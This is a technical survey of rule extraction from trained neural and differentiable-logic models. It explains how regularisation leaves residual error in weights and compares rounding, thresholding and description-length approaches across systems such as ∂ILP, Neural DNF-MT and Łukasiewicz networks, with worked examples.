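# Extracting readable logical rules from trained models that keep some error

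## Rules, soft models and the error that regularisation leaves

Rule extraction turns a trained machine-learning model into logical rules that a person can read and check. Sometimes the model is an ordinary neural network, whose individual weights have no obvious meaning. In other cases the designers have given every weight a logical role, such as "this condition belongs to this rule", where 1 means yes and 0 means no. Training such a model with a penalty on complicated weights should, in principle, produce a short, readable program. In practice the penalty usually leaves some error as well. The weights stop at values such as 0.9 or 0.1, so the model only approximates a program, and researchers disagree about how to turn this approximation into rules that one can trust.

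The rules come from logic programming, a family of languages whose basic unit is an if-then statement. Learning such rules from examples is called inductive logic programming (ILP). *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) describes the goal of ILP as finding a set of rules that, together with background knowledge, entails as many positive examples and as few negative ones as possible.

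### Facts, clauses and forward chaining

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *A Critical Review of Inductive Logic Programming Techniques for Explainable AI*, use a family of nine people, a to i, and eight facts about them:

```
father(a,b)   father(a,c)   father(b,d)   father(b,e)
mother(i,a)   mother(c,f)   mother(c,g)   mother(f,h)
```

A fact applies a relation to named individuals: father(a,b) means that a is the father of b. A clause, or rule, has the form "head if body". Capital letters are variables, for which any individual may stand, and a comma in the body means "and". Three clauses are enough to define grandparents:

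```
parent(X,Y)      ← father(X,Y)
parent(X,Y)      ← mother(X,Y)
grandparent(X,Y) ← parent(X,Z), parent(Z,Y)
```

A set of clauses like this is a logic program. One way to run it is forward chaining, which starts from the known facts, finds every way of filling in the variables that makes a body true, adds the matching heads to the facts, and repeats until a round adds nothing new. Here the first round adds eight parent facts. The second adds seven grandparent facts, including grandparent(i,b), through a, and grandparent(c,h), through f. The third adds nothing, so the process stops.

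A clause may also use its own head relation in its body, which can make the chain longer. In *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, Evans and Grefenstette (2017) trace a program that defines "connected" as one edge or an edge followed by a connection. The program derives nine connections from three edges in a loop and then halts. They use only Datalog, a simple form of logic program without function symbols, because forward chaining in Datalog always terminates.

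### From discrete search to soft models

Learning goes in the opposite direction, from labelled examples to clauses. Zhang and colleagues label seven pairs in the family as grandparents and eight as not, and the three clauses above derive all seven and none of the eight. Finding such clauses is difficult because there are so many possible programs. With four relations, three variables and two conditions in each clause body, each condition can take 36 forms (four relations, nine ways to fill two places), which gives 630 different bodies for a single head. A program may include or omit each of the resulting clauses, so there are 2⁶³⁰ possible programs, a number with 190 digits. ILP systems reduce this number with a language bias, a set of restrictions on what a clause may look like. Cropper and Dumančić consider choosing a good bias one of the major challenges of the field.

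Size is one problem. Another is that a clause is either in the program or out of it, so the number of mistakes changes in jumps and gives gradient descent no slope to follow. Early ILP systems also required a perfect fit, so a single mislabelled pair could rule out the correct program, though later symbolic systems have eased this limitation. A soft model avoids both the jumps and the need for a perfect fit by replacing the on-off choices with real-valued weights and the two truth values with degrees between 0 and 1. A small change in a weight then makes a small change in the error, so gradient descent can do the search.

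The weights can play their logical role in more than one way. Perreault, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification*, give each possible condition a membership weight. Leaving aside negation and their allowance for unobserved causes, the truth of a rule body is a product with one factor for each condition:

truth of body = ∏ⱼ [1 − aⱼ(1 − xⱼ)]

Here xⱼ is the truth of condition j and aⱼ is its weight. When aⱼ = 1, the factor equals xⱼ, so the condition counts in full. When aⱼ = 0, the factor is 1, so the condition has no effect. At weights in between, a failed condition lowers the truth of the body but doesn't make it 0. With two conditions at weight 0.9, the body has truth 1 when both hold, 0.1 when one fails and 0.01 when both fail. Perreault and colleagues note that their formulas match logical AND and OR when the inputs are binary, every weight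 is −1, 0 or 1 (a negative weight stands for "not") and the allowance for unobserved causes is turned off. They therefore discretise the weights after training.

*GLIDR* (Johnson, Kerce and Fekri, 2025) instead learns which relation to put in the slot for each pair of variables in a rule. Each slot holds a probability distribution over all the available relations and a placeholder that is always true, which removes the slot from the rule. *ANDRE* (2026) has only three options for each candidate condition: the condition itself, its negation, or the constant 1. In all these designs, the finished rule is supposed to appear when the weights settle at the extremes. Until then, Johnson and colleagues warn, the soft model blends several lines of reasoning, and its output may not match that of any particular rule.

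### How a penalty leaves error

Regularisation pushes the weights towards the extremes, which fitting the data alone may not do. It adds a term to the training loss, multiplied by a strength λ, that penalises some weights more than others.

An L1 penalty adds λ∑|w| to the loss. Its slope stays the same size as a weight shrinks, so it can reduce a weakly supported weight to exactly zero. An L2 penalty adds λ∑w², whose slope fades as the weight shrinks, so it makes weights small but seldom exactly zero. An entropy penalty favours definite choices. For an on-off weight, it adds λ[−w log w − (1−w) log(1−w)], which is zero at w = 0 and w = 1 and largest at w = 0.5. For a slot with many options, it favours putting all the weight on one option.

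One weight is enough to see the cost. Suppose the right value is w = 1, because the condition really does belong to the rule, and let the misfit to the data be (w−1)². With an L1 penalty, training minimises

(w − 1)² + λ|w|

For positive w, the derivative of the objective is 2(w−1) + λ, which is zero at w = 1 − λ/2. At λ = 0.2 this gives w = 0.9 and a squared error of 0.01, although w = 1 would fit the data exactly. The squared error and penalty add up to 0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19 at w = 0.9, compared with 0 + 0.20 = 0.20 at w = 1. More training will not remove this error, because w = 0.9 minimises the objective. An L2 penalty of the same strength gives w = 1/(1+λ), about 0.83, and a squared error of about 0.028.

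Rounding 0.9 up to 1 repairs the damage here, but rounding can fail for a rule that rarely applies. If the condition affects a share q of the training cases, the misfit becomes q(w−1)² and the minimum moves to w = 1 − λ/(2q), or to 0 once q falls to λ/2. At λ = 0.2, a condition that affects half the cases gets weight 0.8, one that affects 15 per cent gets 0.33, and one that affects 10 per cent or fewer gets 0. Rounding at one half therefore restores the common rule but deletes the rare ones, even if they are correct.

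In the one-weight problem, the entropy penalty leaves w = 1 as an exact minimum, with no shrinkage. But it also lets training settle at w = 0, and a strong penalty widens the range of starting weights that lead there. At λ = 2, with natural logarithms, any start below about 0.34 ends at this wrong answer. A penalty's effect also depends on what it acts on. Johnson and colleagues report that GLIDR benefits from high weight decay, a close relative of L2, at a setting near 0.1. In their model the decay shrinks the raw scores behind each slot's distribution, and scores near zero make that distribution flatter, so on its own this penalty works against a clear-cut choice of relation.

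### From rule extraction to differentiable logic

Researchers were using penalties to make networks readable long before differentiable ILP. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers and dates the first method to 1988. Many more methods followed in the 1990s, after which interest declined until the recent demand for interpretable models revived it. The terms still used for the types of method come from a 1995 taxonomy. Decompositional methods write a rule for each unit in the network, while pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) traces pedagogical methods to Craven and Shavlik, who in 1994 framed extraction as a learning problem in which the target is the network's function.

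Decompositional methods, which open the network, take a lot of computation because they have to find which input combinations activate each unit, and a unit with n binary inputs has up to 2ⁿ combinations to consider. Regularisation can reduce this search by thinning out the connections first. *NN2Rules* (2022) describes one such method, FERNN, which trains the network so that unimportant links get small weights and then prunes them. *Discovery of Rules and Generalization by Structural Learning of Neural Networks* (Ishikawa and Yamamoto, 1994) uses "structural learning with forgetting" to find Boolean rules that sort mushrooms into edible and poisonous.

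This early work also addressed the loss of rare rules. *Rule extraction by successive regularization* (Ishikawa, 2000) extracts a few dominant rules at an early stage and leaves the less dominant rules and the exceptions for later stages. This is a sensible approach because, as the arithmetic above shows, a single fixed λ removes anything infrequent. In *Towards understandable deep learning in stacked autoencoders* (2019), Ishikawa recalled that he had proposed the L1 norm in the 1990s to make networks understandable, but judged that it was not enough for deep networks. Deep networks spread a concept over many units, so even a sparse one can be unreadable.

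Networks with logical parts go back just as far. Perreault and colleagues credit the first explicit AND and OR neurons to Pedrycz in 1993. The weights in these neurons reversed the usual convention, so 0 meant that an input counted. Perreault and colleagues also describe a 1994 system by Towell and Shavlik that loaded expert rules into an ordinary network and refined them by training. The loading worked, but nobody could extract the rules afterwards.

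ILP grew out of logic. Cropper and Dumančić trace it from Plotkin's 1971 work on generalising clauses, through Shapiro's 1983 work on inducing Prolog programs and Quinlan's 1990 system FOIL, to Muggleton, who founded the field under its present name in 1991. Differentiable systems such as Evans and Grefenstette's ∂ILP later introduced gradient descent. ∂ILP puts trainable weights on candidate clauses, but memory limits kept it to small problems. Other differentiable systems, such as Neural-LP and DRUM, needed less memory and scaled further, but they allowed only chain-like rules, in which each condition links to the next, as in the grandparent clause. GLIDR has since allowed rules with branches and cycles.

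### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

Saying that extracted rules are "off by a little" can mean any of three things. Residual error is the error the soft model still makes on its task after training has balanced fit against penalty. The discretisation gap is the change in task error when the discrete program replaces the soft model. Distance from the intended program is the difference between what the extracted rules derive and what the rules behind the data would derive, on any set of facts, not only the training family. Differences in wording don't count towards this distance, since the same logical formula can be written in many equivalent ways.

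In the family tree, a soft model can classify every labelled pair correctly and still yield a rule that misses most grandparent pairs. Suppose the model scores each pair by the two-step path between them, and training ends with weight 0.51 on father and 0.49 on mother in both steps. Every true grandparent pair then scores between about 0.24 and 0.26 and every other pair scores 0, so with a cut-off at 0.2 the model gets all fifteen labelled pairs right. Keeping only the heavier relation in each step gives the rule grandparent(X,Y) ← father(X,Z), father(Z,Y), which finds only two of the seven grandparent pairs. The table compares this case with three others.

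| Soft model | Residual error | Discretisation gap | Distance from intended program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weight on the right clause, but one of 15 labels is wrong | 1/15 | 0 | none |
| L1 penalty holds the one weight at 0.9 | 0.01 (squared error) | −0.01 | none |
| Weight split 0.51/0.49 between father and mother | 0 | +5/15 | misses every line that includes a mother |
| Full weight on father, after training on records that list only fathers | 0 | 0 | misses every line that includes a mother |

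No measurement on the training data would reveal the error in the last row. Split weights also occur in practice. Johnson and colleagues extracted a rule for "niece" from a family dataset, and its soft weights had divided between aunt and uncle. Their extraction step may write "aunt or uncle" when the weights are close, and the same approach would fix the grandparent example. In the niece rule, however, the remaining conditions forced the relative to be a brother, so the rule failed for aunts. They tried several such heuristics and found none that worked best across all rules. They add that extraction usually loses some performance, and that the size of the loss depends on how far the weights have converged.

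Three further terms describe how closely extracted rules match the model, whether or not the model's predictions are true. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the rules and the model give the same answer. Rules are sound if, on every dataset, they derive only facts that the model predicts, and complete if, on every dataset, they derive all the facts that it predicts. Rules that are both sound and complete are faithful. (El Mekkaoui and colleagues instead use "completeness" for the share of examples that the rules cover.) The father-only rule taken from the split weights is sound but badly incomplete, with a fidelity of 10/15 on the labelled pairs.

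### Four views and three questions

Some researchers think the leftover error is mostly shrinkage, such as a weight of 0.9 that should be 1, so they would round the weights and read off the program. Others think the problem is the objective. If L1 or L2 puts the minimum in the wrong place, they would replace the objective, for example with description length, which is the number of bits needed to write down the model plus the number needed to encode the data given the model. Other researchers accept a rule only when they can prove that it holds for the model, even if that leaves much of the model's behaviour without a rule. Others would use symbolic tools to search for a program, then repair it with as few changes as possible until it passes the cases it initially failed.

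These views differ on three questions. The first is whether converting the weights to discrete rules preserves what the model does. The second is whether the recovered rules match the rules that produced the data, which researchers can check only when they chose those rules themselves. The third is whether the data single out one intended program or also allow reasoning shortcuts, which are solutions that satisfy the rules and the labels but give the concepts unintended meanings.

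## The view that the remaining error can be rounded away

The simplest way to get a program out of a soft model is to round every weight to the nearest value that has a logical meaning, then read off the rules. The argument for rounding is that designers of these models choose formulas that turn into ordinary logic at certain weights, so a model whose weights are close to those values already identifies a program. *Neural DNF-MT* (Baugh, Dickens and Russo, 2025) describes a network in which the weights with a logical meaning are −6, 0 and 6. It proves that at those values, the network and its translation into rules always agree on inputs that are definitely true or definitely false. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (Leandro, 2026) builds on a similar result for weights of −1, 0 and 1.

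Supporters can also explain why trained weights fall short of these values. In the one-weight example above, the missing 0.1 came from the L1 penalty and carried no information about the rule. Perreault and colleagues offer another reading, in which a weight of 0.9 is a 90 per cent probability that the rule needs the condition. On this reading, the rule either needs the condition or doesn't, and rounding the weight to 1 gives the more probable rule.

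Rounding may even repair mistakes. Suppose a rule's real conditions all hold, but its body also contains seven irrelevant conditions at weight 0.1, all of which fail. The product formula for rule bodies then gives a truth value of 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. With a cut-off of 0.5, the soft model wrongly rejects the case. Rounding the seven weights to 0 brings the truth value back to 1.

All this is persuasive for weights that end up near their targets. Weights that stop halfway are harder, and each method treats them differently.

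### Choosing between whole clauses

∂ILP, the 2018 system that much of this work starts from, assigns weights to complete clauses, so training only has to select from a list. In Evans and Grefenstette's even-number example, the system receives zero(0), the successor facts succ(0,1), succ(1,2) and so on up to 10, and a label for each number.

The user first supplies a template. It lists any helper relations the system may invent (here a single two-place relation called pred) and sets the number of rounds of forward chaining. For each clause, it also sets how many extra variables the body may use and whether it may include relations the system is still learning.

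∂ILP then generates every clause that fits the template. Each body has exactly two conditions, no clause names a particular individual, and no relation takes more than two arguments. It discards a clause if a variable in the head is missing from the body, if the head also appears in the body, or if the clause repeats another with its conditions swapped.

Every relation gets two clauses, and the weights apply to pairs. Let W[j,k] be the raw score for defining a relation by clause j from its first template and clause k from its second. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

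p[j,k] = exp(W[j,k]) / ∑ exp(W), summed over all pairs

Evans and Grefenstette also tried a separate list of scores for each template, which takes less memory, but it did much worse on the tasks.

Forward chaining now runs on degrees of truth. Known facts start at 1 and all others at 0, and each round has four steps:

1. Each clause gives its head the product of the truth values of its two conditions. If several ways of filling in the variables lead to the same head, the largest product counts.
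2. Each pair of clauses passes on the larger of its two results.
3. The system averages the results of all pairs, weighted by the probabilities p.
4. It merges this average with the old truth value: new = old + derived − old × derived.

Suppose the right pair for "even" has probability 0.9, the other pairs derive nothing, and pred already has its correct definition. After one round, even(0) has truth 0.9. After two rounds, even(2) has truth 0.81, and after three rounds its truth is 0.98, because the merging step raises a fact's truth each time the clauses derive it again. Errors grow in the same way. If a wrong pair with probability 0.1 derives a false fact in every round, that fact's truth is 0.1 after one round, 0.19 after two, and 0.65 after ten.

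Training compares the final truth values with the labels and adjusts only the clause scores, for 6,000 steps. Because false facts grow with every round, the loss rises sharply if leftover probability causes a visible mistake. Leftover probability that causes no mistake on the training data costs nothing, since the loss is plain cross-entropy with no penalty for indecision. For the even numbers, one solution was:

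```
even(X)   ← zero(X)
even(X)   ← even(Y), pred(Y,X)
pred(X,Y) ← succ(X,Z), succ(Z,Y)
```

The system invented pred to mean "Y is two more than X". The program works for numbers of any size, although the training data only went up to 10.

Other designs don't need the template, which fixes the shape of the rules beforehand. Baugh and colleagues describe one of these, Differentiable Logic Machines, a 2021 system by Zimmer and colleagues that also performs a soft version of forward chaining. It avoids the template by attaching weights to the relations inside a rule instead of to complete rules.

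### Entropy and the 0.1 threshold

To see how far ∂ILP has settled, Evans and Grefenstette measure the entropy of the clause probabilities, which they call the "fuzziness" of the solution:

H = −∑ p log p

With natural logarithms, an even split between two pairs has entropy 0.69, a 0.9/0.1 split has 0.33, and putting all the weight on one pair gives 0. On tasks with error-free data, ∂ILP's entropy fell to effectively zero whenever it avoided a poor local minimum, though a softmax never gives exactly zero. This is some of the best evidence for the rounding view, because rounding the weights in these runs would change them very little.

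A model with low entropy has settled on a rule, but the rule may be wrong. Evans and Grefenstette also trained ∂ILP on data with a growing share of wrong labels. In some tasks, entropy fell again as the share approached 100 per cent. If every label for "even" is wrong, the system learns a clear rule for the odd numbers, with zero entropy.

∂ILP extracts a program by printing every clause whose probability exceeds 0.1, a threshold that Evans and Grefenstette call arbitrary. The threshold makes no difference when one pair of clauses has nearly all the probability. If two pairs have probabilities of 0.85 and 0.12, however, the printed program contains the clauses of both and derives everything that either pair derives, although the second pair had little influence in the soft model. If no clause exceeds 0.1, the printed program is empty.

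∂ILP has no procedure for resolving undecided weights. Evans and Grefenstette instead suggest training from perhaps 100 random starts, since only some succeed on the harder tasks, and keeping the run with the lowest training loss. They consider this safe because ∂ILP can express only general rules, so it can't lower the loss by memorising individual cases. Even without memorisation, two general rules can fit the same training data and disagree on other cases, as the father-only rule showed.

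### Weights that translate exactly

Neural DNF-MT assembles its rules from individual conditions and needs no list of clauses. It learns policies, which determine what an agent does in each situation, by reinforcement learning, which means learning from rewards. DNF stands for disjunctive normal form, an OR of ANDs. A layer of AND nodes forms the rule bodies, and a layer of OR nodes, one for each action, combines the bodies that lead to that action. Every node computes

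y = tanh(∑ᵢ wᵢxᵢ + β), with β = δ(maxᵢ|wᵢ| − ∑ᵢ|wᵢ|)

The inputs run from −1 (false) to 1 (true), and a negative weight means "not". The logical bias β determines the type of node. When δ = 1, the node is an AND. For example, two conditions with weight 6 give β = 6 − 12 = −6. The sum is then 12 − 6 = 6 if both conditions hold and 0 − 6 = −6 if one fails. Since tanh(6) is about 0.99999, the output is practically 1 or −1. When δ = −1, the bias is +6 and the node is an OR, with a negative sum only if both conditions fail. Baugh and colleagues increase the magnitude of δ from 0.1 to 1 during training, because the network may learn nothing if the bias starts at full strength.

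A softmax across the OR nodes turns their sums into action probabilities. Baugh and colleagues then add four penalties to the usual reinforcement-learning loss:

- The average of |w(6 − |w|)| over the weights of the OR nodes, which is zero at 0, 6 and −6 and has its peak at 3 and −3.
- The average distance of the AND nodes' outputs from 1 or −1.
- The same distance for any concepts that an extra network, called an encoder, invents from complex input such as an image.
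- A cross-entropy term that pulls the truth value of each action's own OR node towards the probability of that action. If one action has probability close to 1, its node should end up true and all the others false.

The strength of these penalties depends on their coefficients. In the experiments with simple corridors, Baugh and colleagues set the first two to zero, and in the card game Blackjack they set the weight penalty to one millionth and left the AND penalty at zero. Many weights therefore reached the rounding stage with little pressure to settle, and the losses described below don't show what stronger regularisation would have done.

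### What each stage of the conversion costs

After training, the conversion has four stages. If the network has an encoder, an extra stage first rounds the encoder's concepts to true or false.

Pruning removes connections one at a time. If the best policy is deterministic, with one right action in each situation, a connection is removed only if the agent still follows the same path without it. If the policy has to mix actions at random, every action probability in every state must stay within 0.001 of its value in the trained policy. Pruning repeats until a full pass removes no connections.

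Thresholding then sets each weight whose absolute value is at least a cut-off τ to 6 or −6, according to its sign, and sets the rest to 0. A hard step function replaces tanh. A single τ applies to both layers for a deterministic policy, but only the AND layer changes for a random policy, because the OR layer must still produce probabilities. The choice of τ is supposed to keep the agent's behaviour within the limits used for pruning.

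After another round of pruning, the method translates each AND node into a rule body and each OR node into several rules with the same head. Deterministic policies become answer set programs, a form of logic program that allows "not". Random policies become programs in ProbLog, a language that attaches probabilities to rules.

Almost all the loss must come from thresholding. The pruning test limits any damage to 0.001, the translation into answer set programs is proven exact, and the ProbLog action probabilities match those of the processed network to three decimal places. Baugh and colleagues also attribute the loss to thresholding, the stage where they saw the Blackjack policy change. The table gives the average return (total reward) before conversion and for the final rules. For ProbLog, they ran the processed network instead of the program because ProbLog queries take too long.

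| Task | Type of rules | Trained network | Final rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three corridors, agent sees its position | deterministic | −3, −4, −4 | −3, −4, −4 |
| Door corridor | deterministic | −8 | −8 |
| Small corridor, agent sees only walls | probabilistic | −9.34 | −9.61 ± 0.13 |
| Five-cell corridor, only walls | probabilistic | −14.21 | −15.36 ± 0.19 |
| Eleven-cell corridor, only walls | probabilistic | −17.43 | −17.36 ± 0.18 |
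| Blackjack | probabilistic | −0.068 | −0.099 ± 0.007 |
| Taxi | probabilistic | 7.42 | 7.60 ± 0.14 |

In the corridors, some cells reverse the left and right actions. An agent that sees its position can learn which ones, and in the smallest corridor it needs only two short rules, left in cell 1 and right everywhere else. Conversion doesn't reduce performance in this case. An agent that sees only walls can't tell the cells apart, so its best policy is a particular mixture of left and right. Rounding the AND nodes changes the values that reach the OR layer, which shifts the mixture.

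The loss in Blackjack is clearer. Conversion lowers the share of games won from 42.2 to 40.8 per cent. The network's preferred action differs from a textbook strategy in 20 per cent of states before conversion and in 28 per cent afterwards. One of the resulting programs also isn't easy to read, because it has 37 ordinary rules and 201 lines of action probabilities.

A model can lose little or nothing on average and still fail completely in a few situations. In the taxi task, which is to pick up a passenger and drive to a hotel, the average return appears to rise, but by little more than the standard error. Yet when the converted networks always took their most probable action, they failed to finish within 200 steps from an average of 3.3 of the 300 possible starting positions. Two of the ten ProbLog evaluations also included journeys that ran out of time.

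### Weights that vote

The door corridor result leaves out the runs that failed. Six of the 32 training runs never learned to finish the task, and Baugh and colleagues link these failures to the added penalties. Of the other 26 runs, 25 gave rules that solved the task in the fewest possible steps, and one failed at thresholding.

In that run, the OR node for one action had three inputs, with weights 1.29, 0.76 and 4.33. In one situation only the input with weight 0.76 was true. The node's sum was about −1.3, so the action was correctly off. Thresholding raised all three weights to 6, so the sum became +6 and the agent had two actions at once.

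This follows from the node formula. When the inputs of an OR node are all definitely true or false, its sum equals twice the total weight of the true inputs minus the largest weight. An input can therefore switch the node on by itself only if its weight is more than half the largest, so an input with weight 0.76 cannot do so when the largest weight is 4.33. Similarly, a single failed condition switches an AND node off only if its weight is more than half the largest.

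Some combinations of weights have no equivalent once each weight is rounded to −6, 0 or 6. For example, an AND node might have weights of 4, 1.5 and 1.5 on conditions A, B and C. It stays on if either B or C fails but switches off if both do, so it computes "A, and at least one of B and C". Rounding all three weights up gives "A and B and C", while rounding the lighter two down gives just "A". No cut-off produces the right rule, because with rounded weights it needs two AND nodes and the network has used only one. The original weights aren't imprecise, since they specify exactly how much each condition counts towards the node's output.

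This is the most serious objection to simple thresholding, and Baugh and colleagues themselves say the stage needs improving or replacing. They suggest no rule for weights that depend on each other. They could have written a ProbLog program for the failed run, but they extracted nothing because the task has a deterministic solution. Perreault and colleagues criticise the same node formula, which comes from the earlier system pix2rule, because the size of a weight doesn't directly express how important the input is.

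### Rounding one weight at a time

Perreault and colleagues' Neural Logic Networks also have AND and OR nodes, but each weight is a probability, so a condition's importance doesn't depend on the largest weight nearby. But the model assumes that whether a rule requires one condition is independent of whether it requires another. Perreault and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't hold for anyone who understands the concepts, since a rule that requires green can't also require red.

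Rounding can remove a condition that a rule needs. Suppose the data contain two copies of the condition that always agree, and training gives each copy a weight of 0.45. When both copies fail, the rule's body has truth 0.55 × 0.55, or about 0.30, and the soft model correctly rejects the case. Rounding both weights at once sets them to 0, so the condition disappears from the rule.

Perreault and colleagues avoid this by rounding greedily, one weight at a time, taking earlier decisions into account, and then retraining briefly. In the example, setting the first copy to 0 would leave a truth of 0.55 when the condition fails, so the case would wrongly pass. Setting it to 1 causes no error, and the second copy can then safely be set to 0. But a greedy method doesn't revisit its decisions, so the rounding order may determine which copy the final rule names, and the two copies may disagree on new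 data.

Their model gives each node a bias to allow for unobserved causes, and this bias can also account for error that no rule could remove. If the outcome follows only 80 per cent of the time when all the visible conditions of a rule hold, the bias can settle at 0.8 while the condition weights go to 1. Without the bias, the condition weights would have to account for the missing 20 per cent. This supports the rounding view, since it removes one reason for weights to stop between 0 and 1. However, the finished rules may keep fractional biases even when every condition is definitely included or excluded.

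In a test on finished tic-tac-toe boards, this model recovered the exact rules for when × has won. An earlier system, the Rule-based Representation Learner, has similar AND and OR nodes but ends in an ordinary weighted sum. It spread the winning lines across many nodes.

### Training until the weights are integers

Training sets the weights of a Łukasiewicz network so that the finished network is a logical formula. In Łukasiewicz logic, "x and y" has the truth value max(0, x + y − 1), "x or y" has min(1, x + y), and "not x" has 1 − x. A neuron can compute all three exactly by adding its weighted inputs and a bias, then limiting the result to between 0 and 1. With two inputs of weight 1, a bias of −1 gives AND and a bias of 0 gives OR.

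But integer weights don't always make a neuron readable. With three inputs of weight 1, a bias of −2 gives AND and a bias of 0 gives OR. A bias of −1 makes the neuron true when at least two inputs are true, which is again a vote. Leandro tries every permitted way of splitting such a neuron into smaller ones and keeps the closest match. For this neuron, one of the closest matches is "(x or y) and z", which agrees with it on seven of the eight combinations of true and false inputs.

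The word "residual" in Leandro's paper refers to skip connections, not leftover error. Skip connections add the input of a block of layers to its output, as in the image-recognition networks called ResNets. The neuron that does this addition always has two inputs of weight 1, so it is an AND if its bias is −1 and an OR if its bias is 0. Neurons inside the block are not guaranteed to be either.

Leandro compares three ways of forcing weights to integers:

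- Levenberg–Marquardt training, a fast optimiser that uses curvature as well as slope, minimises the prediction error and reaches integers only if a good solution lies near them.
- Straight-through estimation calculates every prediction with rounded weights but keeps a continuous copy of each weight for the updates. A copy larger than 1/3 in size counts as 1 or −1.
- Proximal regularisation trains on the prediction error alone for 65 per cent of the time. It then adds an L1 penalty and the term w²(1 − w²), which is zero at −1, 0 and 1.

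On six standard datasets with ten trials each, straight-through estimation and proximal regularisation reached integers in all 60 trials. Levenberg–Marquardt with skip connections did so in 39. It succeeded in all ten trials on MONK-3, a small artificial problem, but in none on breast cancer data, where Leandro extracted no formula. Reaching integers did not guarantee a good rule, however. On five of the six datasets, proximal regularisation collapsed to a network that gives every case the same answer. Its average accuracy on MONK-3 was 47 per cent, compared with 63 for straight-through estimation and 71 for Levenberg–Marquardt.

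The methods also treat weights that are not close to 0 or 1 differently. The proximal term peaks at 0.71, so it pushes a weight of 0.6 down to 0, and the L1 penalty adds to the push. Late in training, Leandro's experiments also use a smoothing function that is meant to move each weight gradually to the nearest integer, but the function as printed is biased towards 0. One pass through its four settings turns 0.7 into about 0.14, which then rounds to 0. Straight-through estimation on its own would round the same weight to 1. The claim that the weights already specify a program is therefore safe only for weights near 0 or 1, because for weights in between, the program depends partly on the rounding method.

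Leandro's most striking formula predicts heart disease from 5 of 22 inputs, with a reported accuracy of 85 per cent. It came from a proximal trial, but the ten proximal trials on that dataset all have an accuracy of 60 per cent, so the successful trial can't be one of them. The result shows that such a formula is possible, but it is little evidence of how often the method finds one.

The MONK-3 formula is easier to check, because the designers of the problem published the rule behind it. In one Levenberg–Marquardt trial, every weight settled after six iterations and the network became

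F = not (body_shape or jacket_colour)

The formula classifies 97.2 per cent of the test cases correctly, and Leandro attributes the other 2.8 per cent to noise in the labels. The designers' definition suggests a different explanation. It makes a case positive if the jacket is not blue and the body is not octagonal, or if the jacket is green and the figure holds a sword. If the formula's two inputs stand for "octagonal" and "blue", the formula matches the first part exactly but omits the second, even though the weights settled perfectly. Of the 432 test cases, 12 are positive only because of the second part, which is 2.8 per cent.

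## The view that the training objective should be changed

Some researchers think rounding the weights comes too late. They argue that the penalty itself causes the residual error, so more training steps, more data or better random starts would not remove it. Under an L1 or L2 penalty, the exact solution is not a local minimum of the loss.

The one-weight example showed this for a single squared error, but it holds more generally. If the misfit to the data is smooth and smallest at the exact solution, its slope there is zero in every direction. The slope of an L1 or L2 penalty is not zero unless every weight is zero, so shrinking the weights slightly from the exact solution lowers the total loss. Dropping the penalty doesn't help, because every finite training set contains accidental patterns, and a flexible model can fit them to get a lower training loss than the true rules.

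### Measuring complexity in bits

Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, propose minimising description length instead of penalising large weights. In symbols, it is

|H| + |D:H|

Here |H| is the number of bits needed to describe the network, and |D:H| is the number needed to encode the data given the network. Encoding a symbol takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the network gives it, so better predictions make |D:H| smaller. Memorising the data also makes |D:H| smaller, but it makes |H| larger because the network has to store the memorised details.

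Short descriptions deserve some trust because there are few of them. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) points out that at most 2ᵏ predictors can have a description of k bits or fewer. A predictor that is wrong on a fifth of all cases has a chance of 0.8⁵⁰, or about 1 in 70,000, of getting 50 random cases right. With at most 1,024 predictors of up to 10 bits, the chance that any predictor this inaccurate passes is below 1.5 per cent. With 30 bits there can be a billion predictors, so passing the same test is very weak evidence of accuracy. This reasoning applies to new cases drawn in the same way as the training cases, but not to much longer inputs.

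The result depends on how the weights are encoded. In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) write each weight as a fraction. One bit gives the sign. The numerator and denominator follow, each encoded as a row of 1s as long as its binary form, a 0 to mark the end of the row, and the binary form itself. For 1/10, the numerator is encoded as 101 and the denominator as 111101010, so the weight takes 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 bits. 1117/50,000 is smaller in value, but its numerator has 11 binary digits and its denominator has 16, so it takes 1 + 23 + 33 = 57 bits.

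| Weight | L1 cost (λ = 1) | L2 cost (λ = 1) | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 9/10 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 19 |
| 1/10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 13 |
| 1117/50,000 | 0.022 | 0.0005 | 57 |

L1 and L2 give 1117/50,000 the smallest penalty of the four, although such a specific number could reflect a quirk of the training sample. The first two rows are relevant to the earlier one-weight problem. Every fraction within 0.1 of 1, apart from 1 itself, takes at least 19 bits. A weight of 1 therefore has both the best fit and the shortest code nearby, so the objective has a local minimum exactly at 1.

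### A network that counts to 72

Lan and his co-authors tested the argument on one formal language, aⁿbⁿ, whose strings have some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. They used an LSTM, a type of network that carries a few memory values from step to step. It reads a string one symbol at a time and predicts the next one.

They first built a "golden" network by hand, which solves the task exactly. One of its memory values goes up by 1 at each a and down by 1 at each b, and the string may end when the value returns to 0. Weights of 127 and 254 keep the network's gates fully open or fully closed, so none of the count is lost. The network is correct on every string up to n = 1,500, and its construction makes it correct for any n.

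They then trained networks of the same shape under 3,360 settings. The best network used no penalty, and they stopped training it when its performance on held-out strings no longer improved. Its longest training string had n = 21, and it handled all strings up to n = 72. At n = 73 it began to accept strings with one b missing.

This network scores better than the golden one under the penalties. At λ = 1, the lowest L1 loss that Lan and colleagues found near the golden network was 2,480, compared with 163 near the trained one, and prediction error contributes only about 0.36 to each figure. A weaker penalty would not put the golden network first, because another network, trained without early stopping, had slightly lower prediction error (0.357 against 0.358) and much smaller weights, so its loss is lower at every λ. The golden network is better by description length, at 3,920 bits against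 5,880 for the best trained network.

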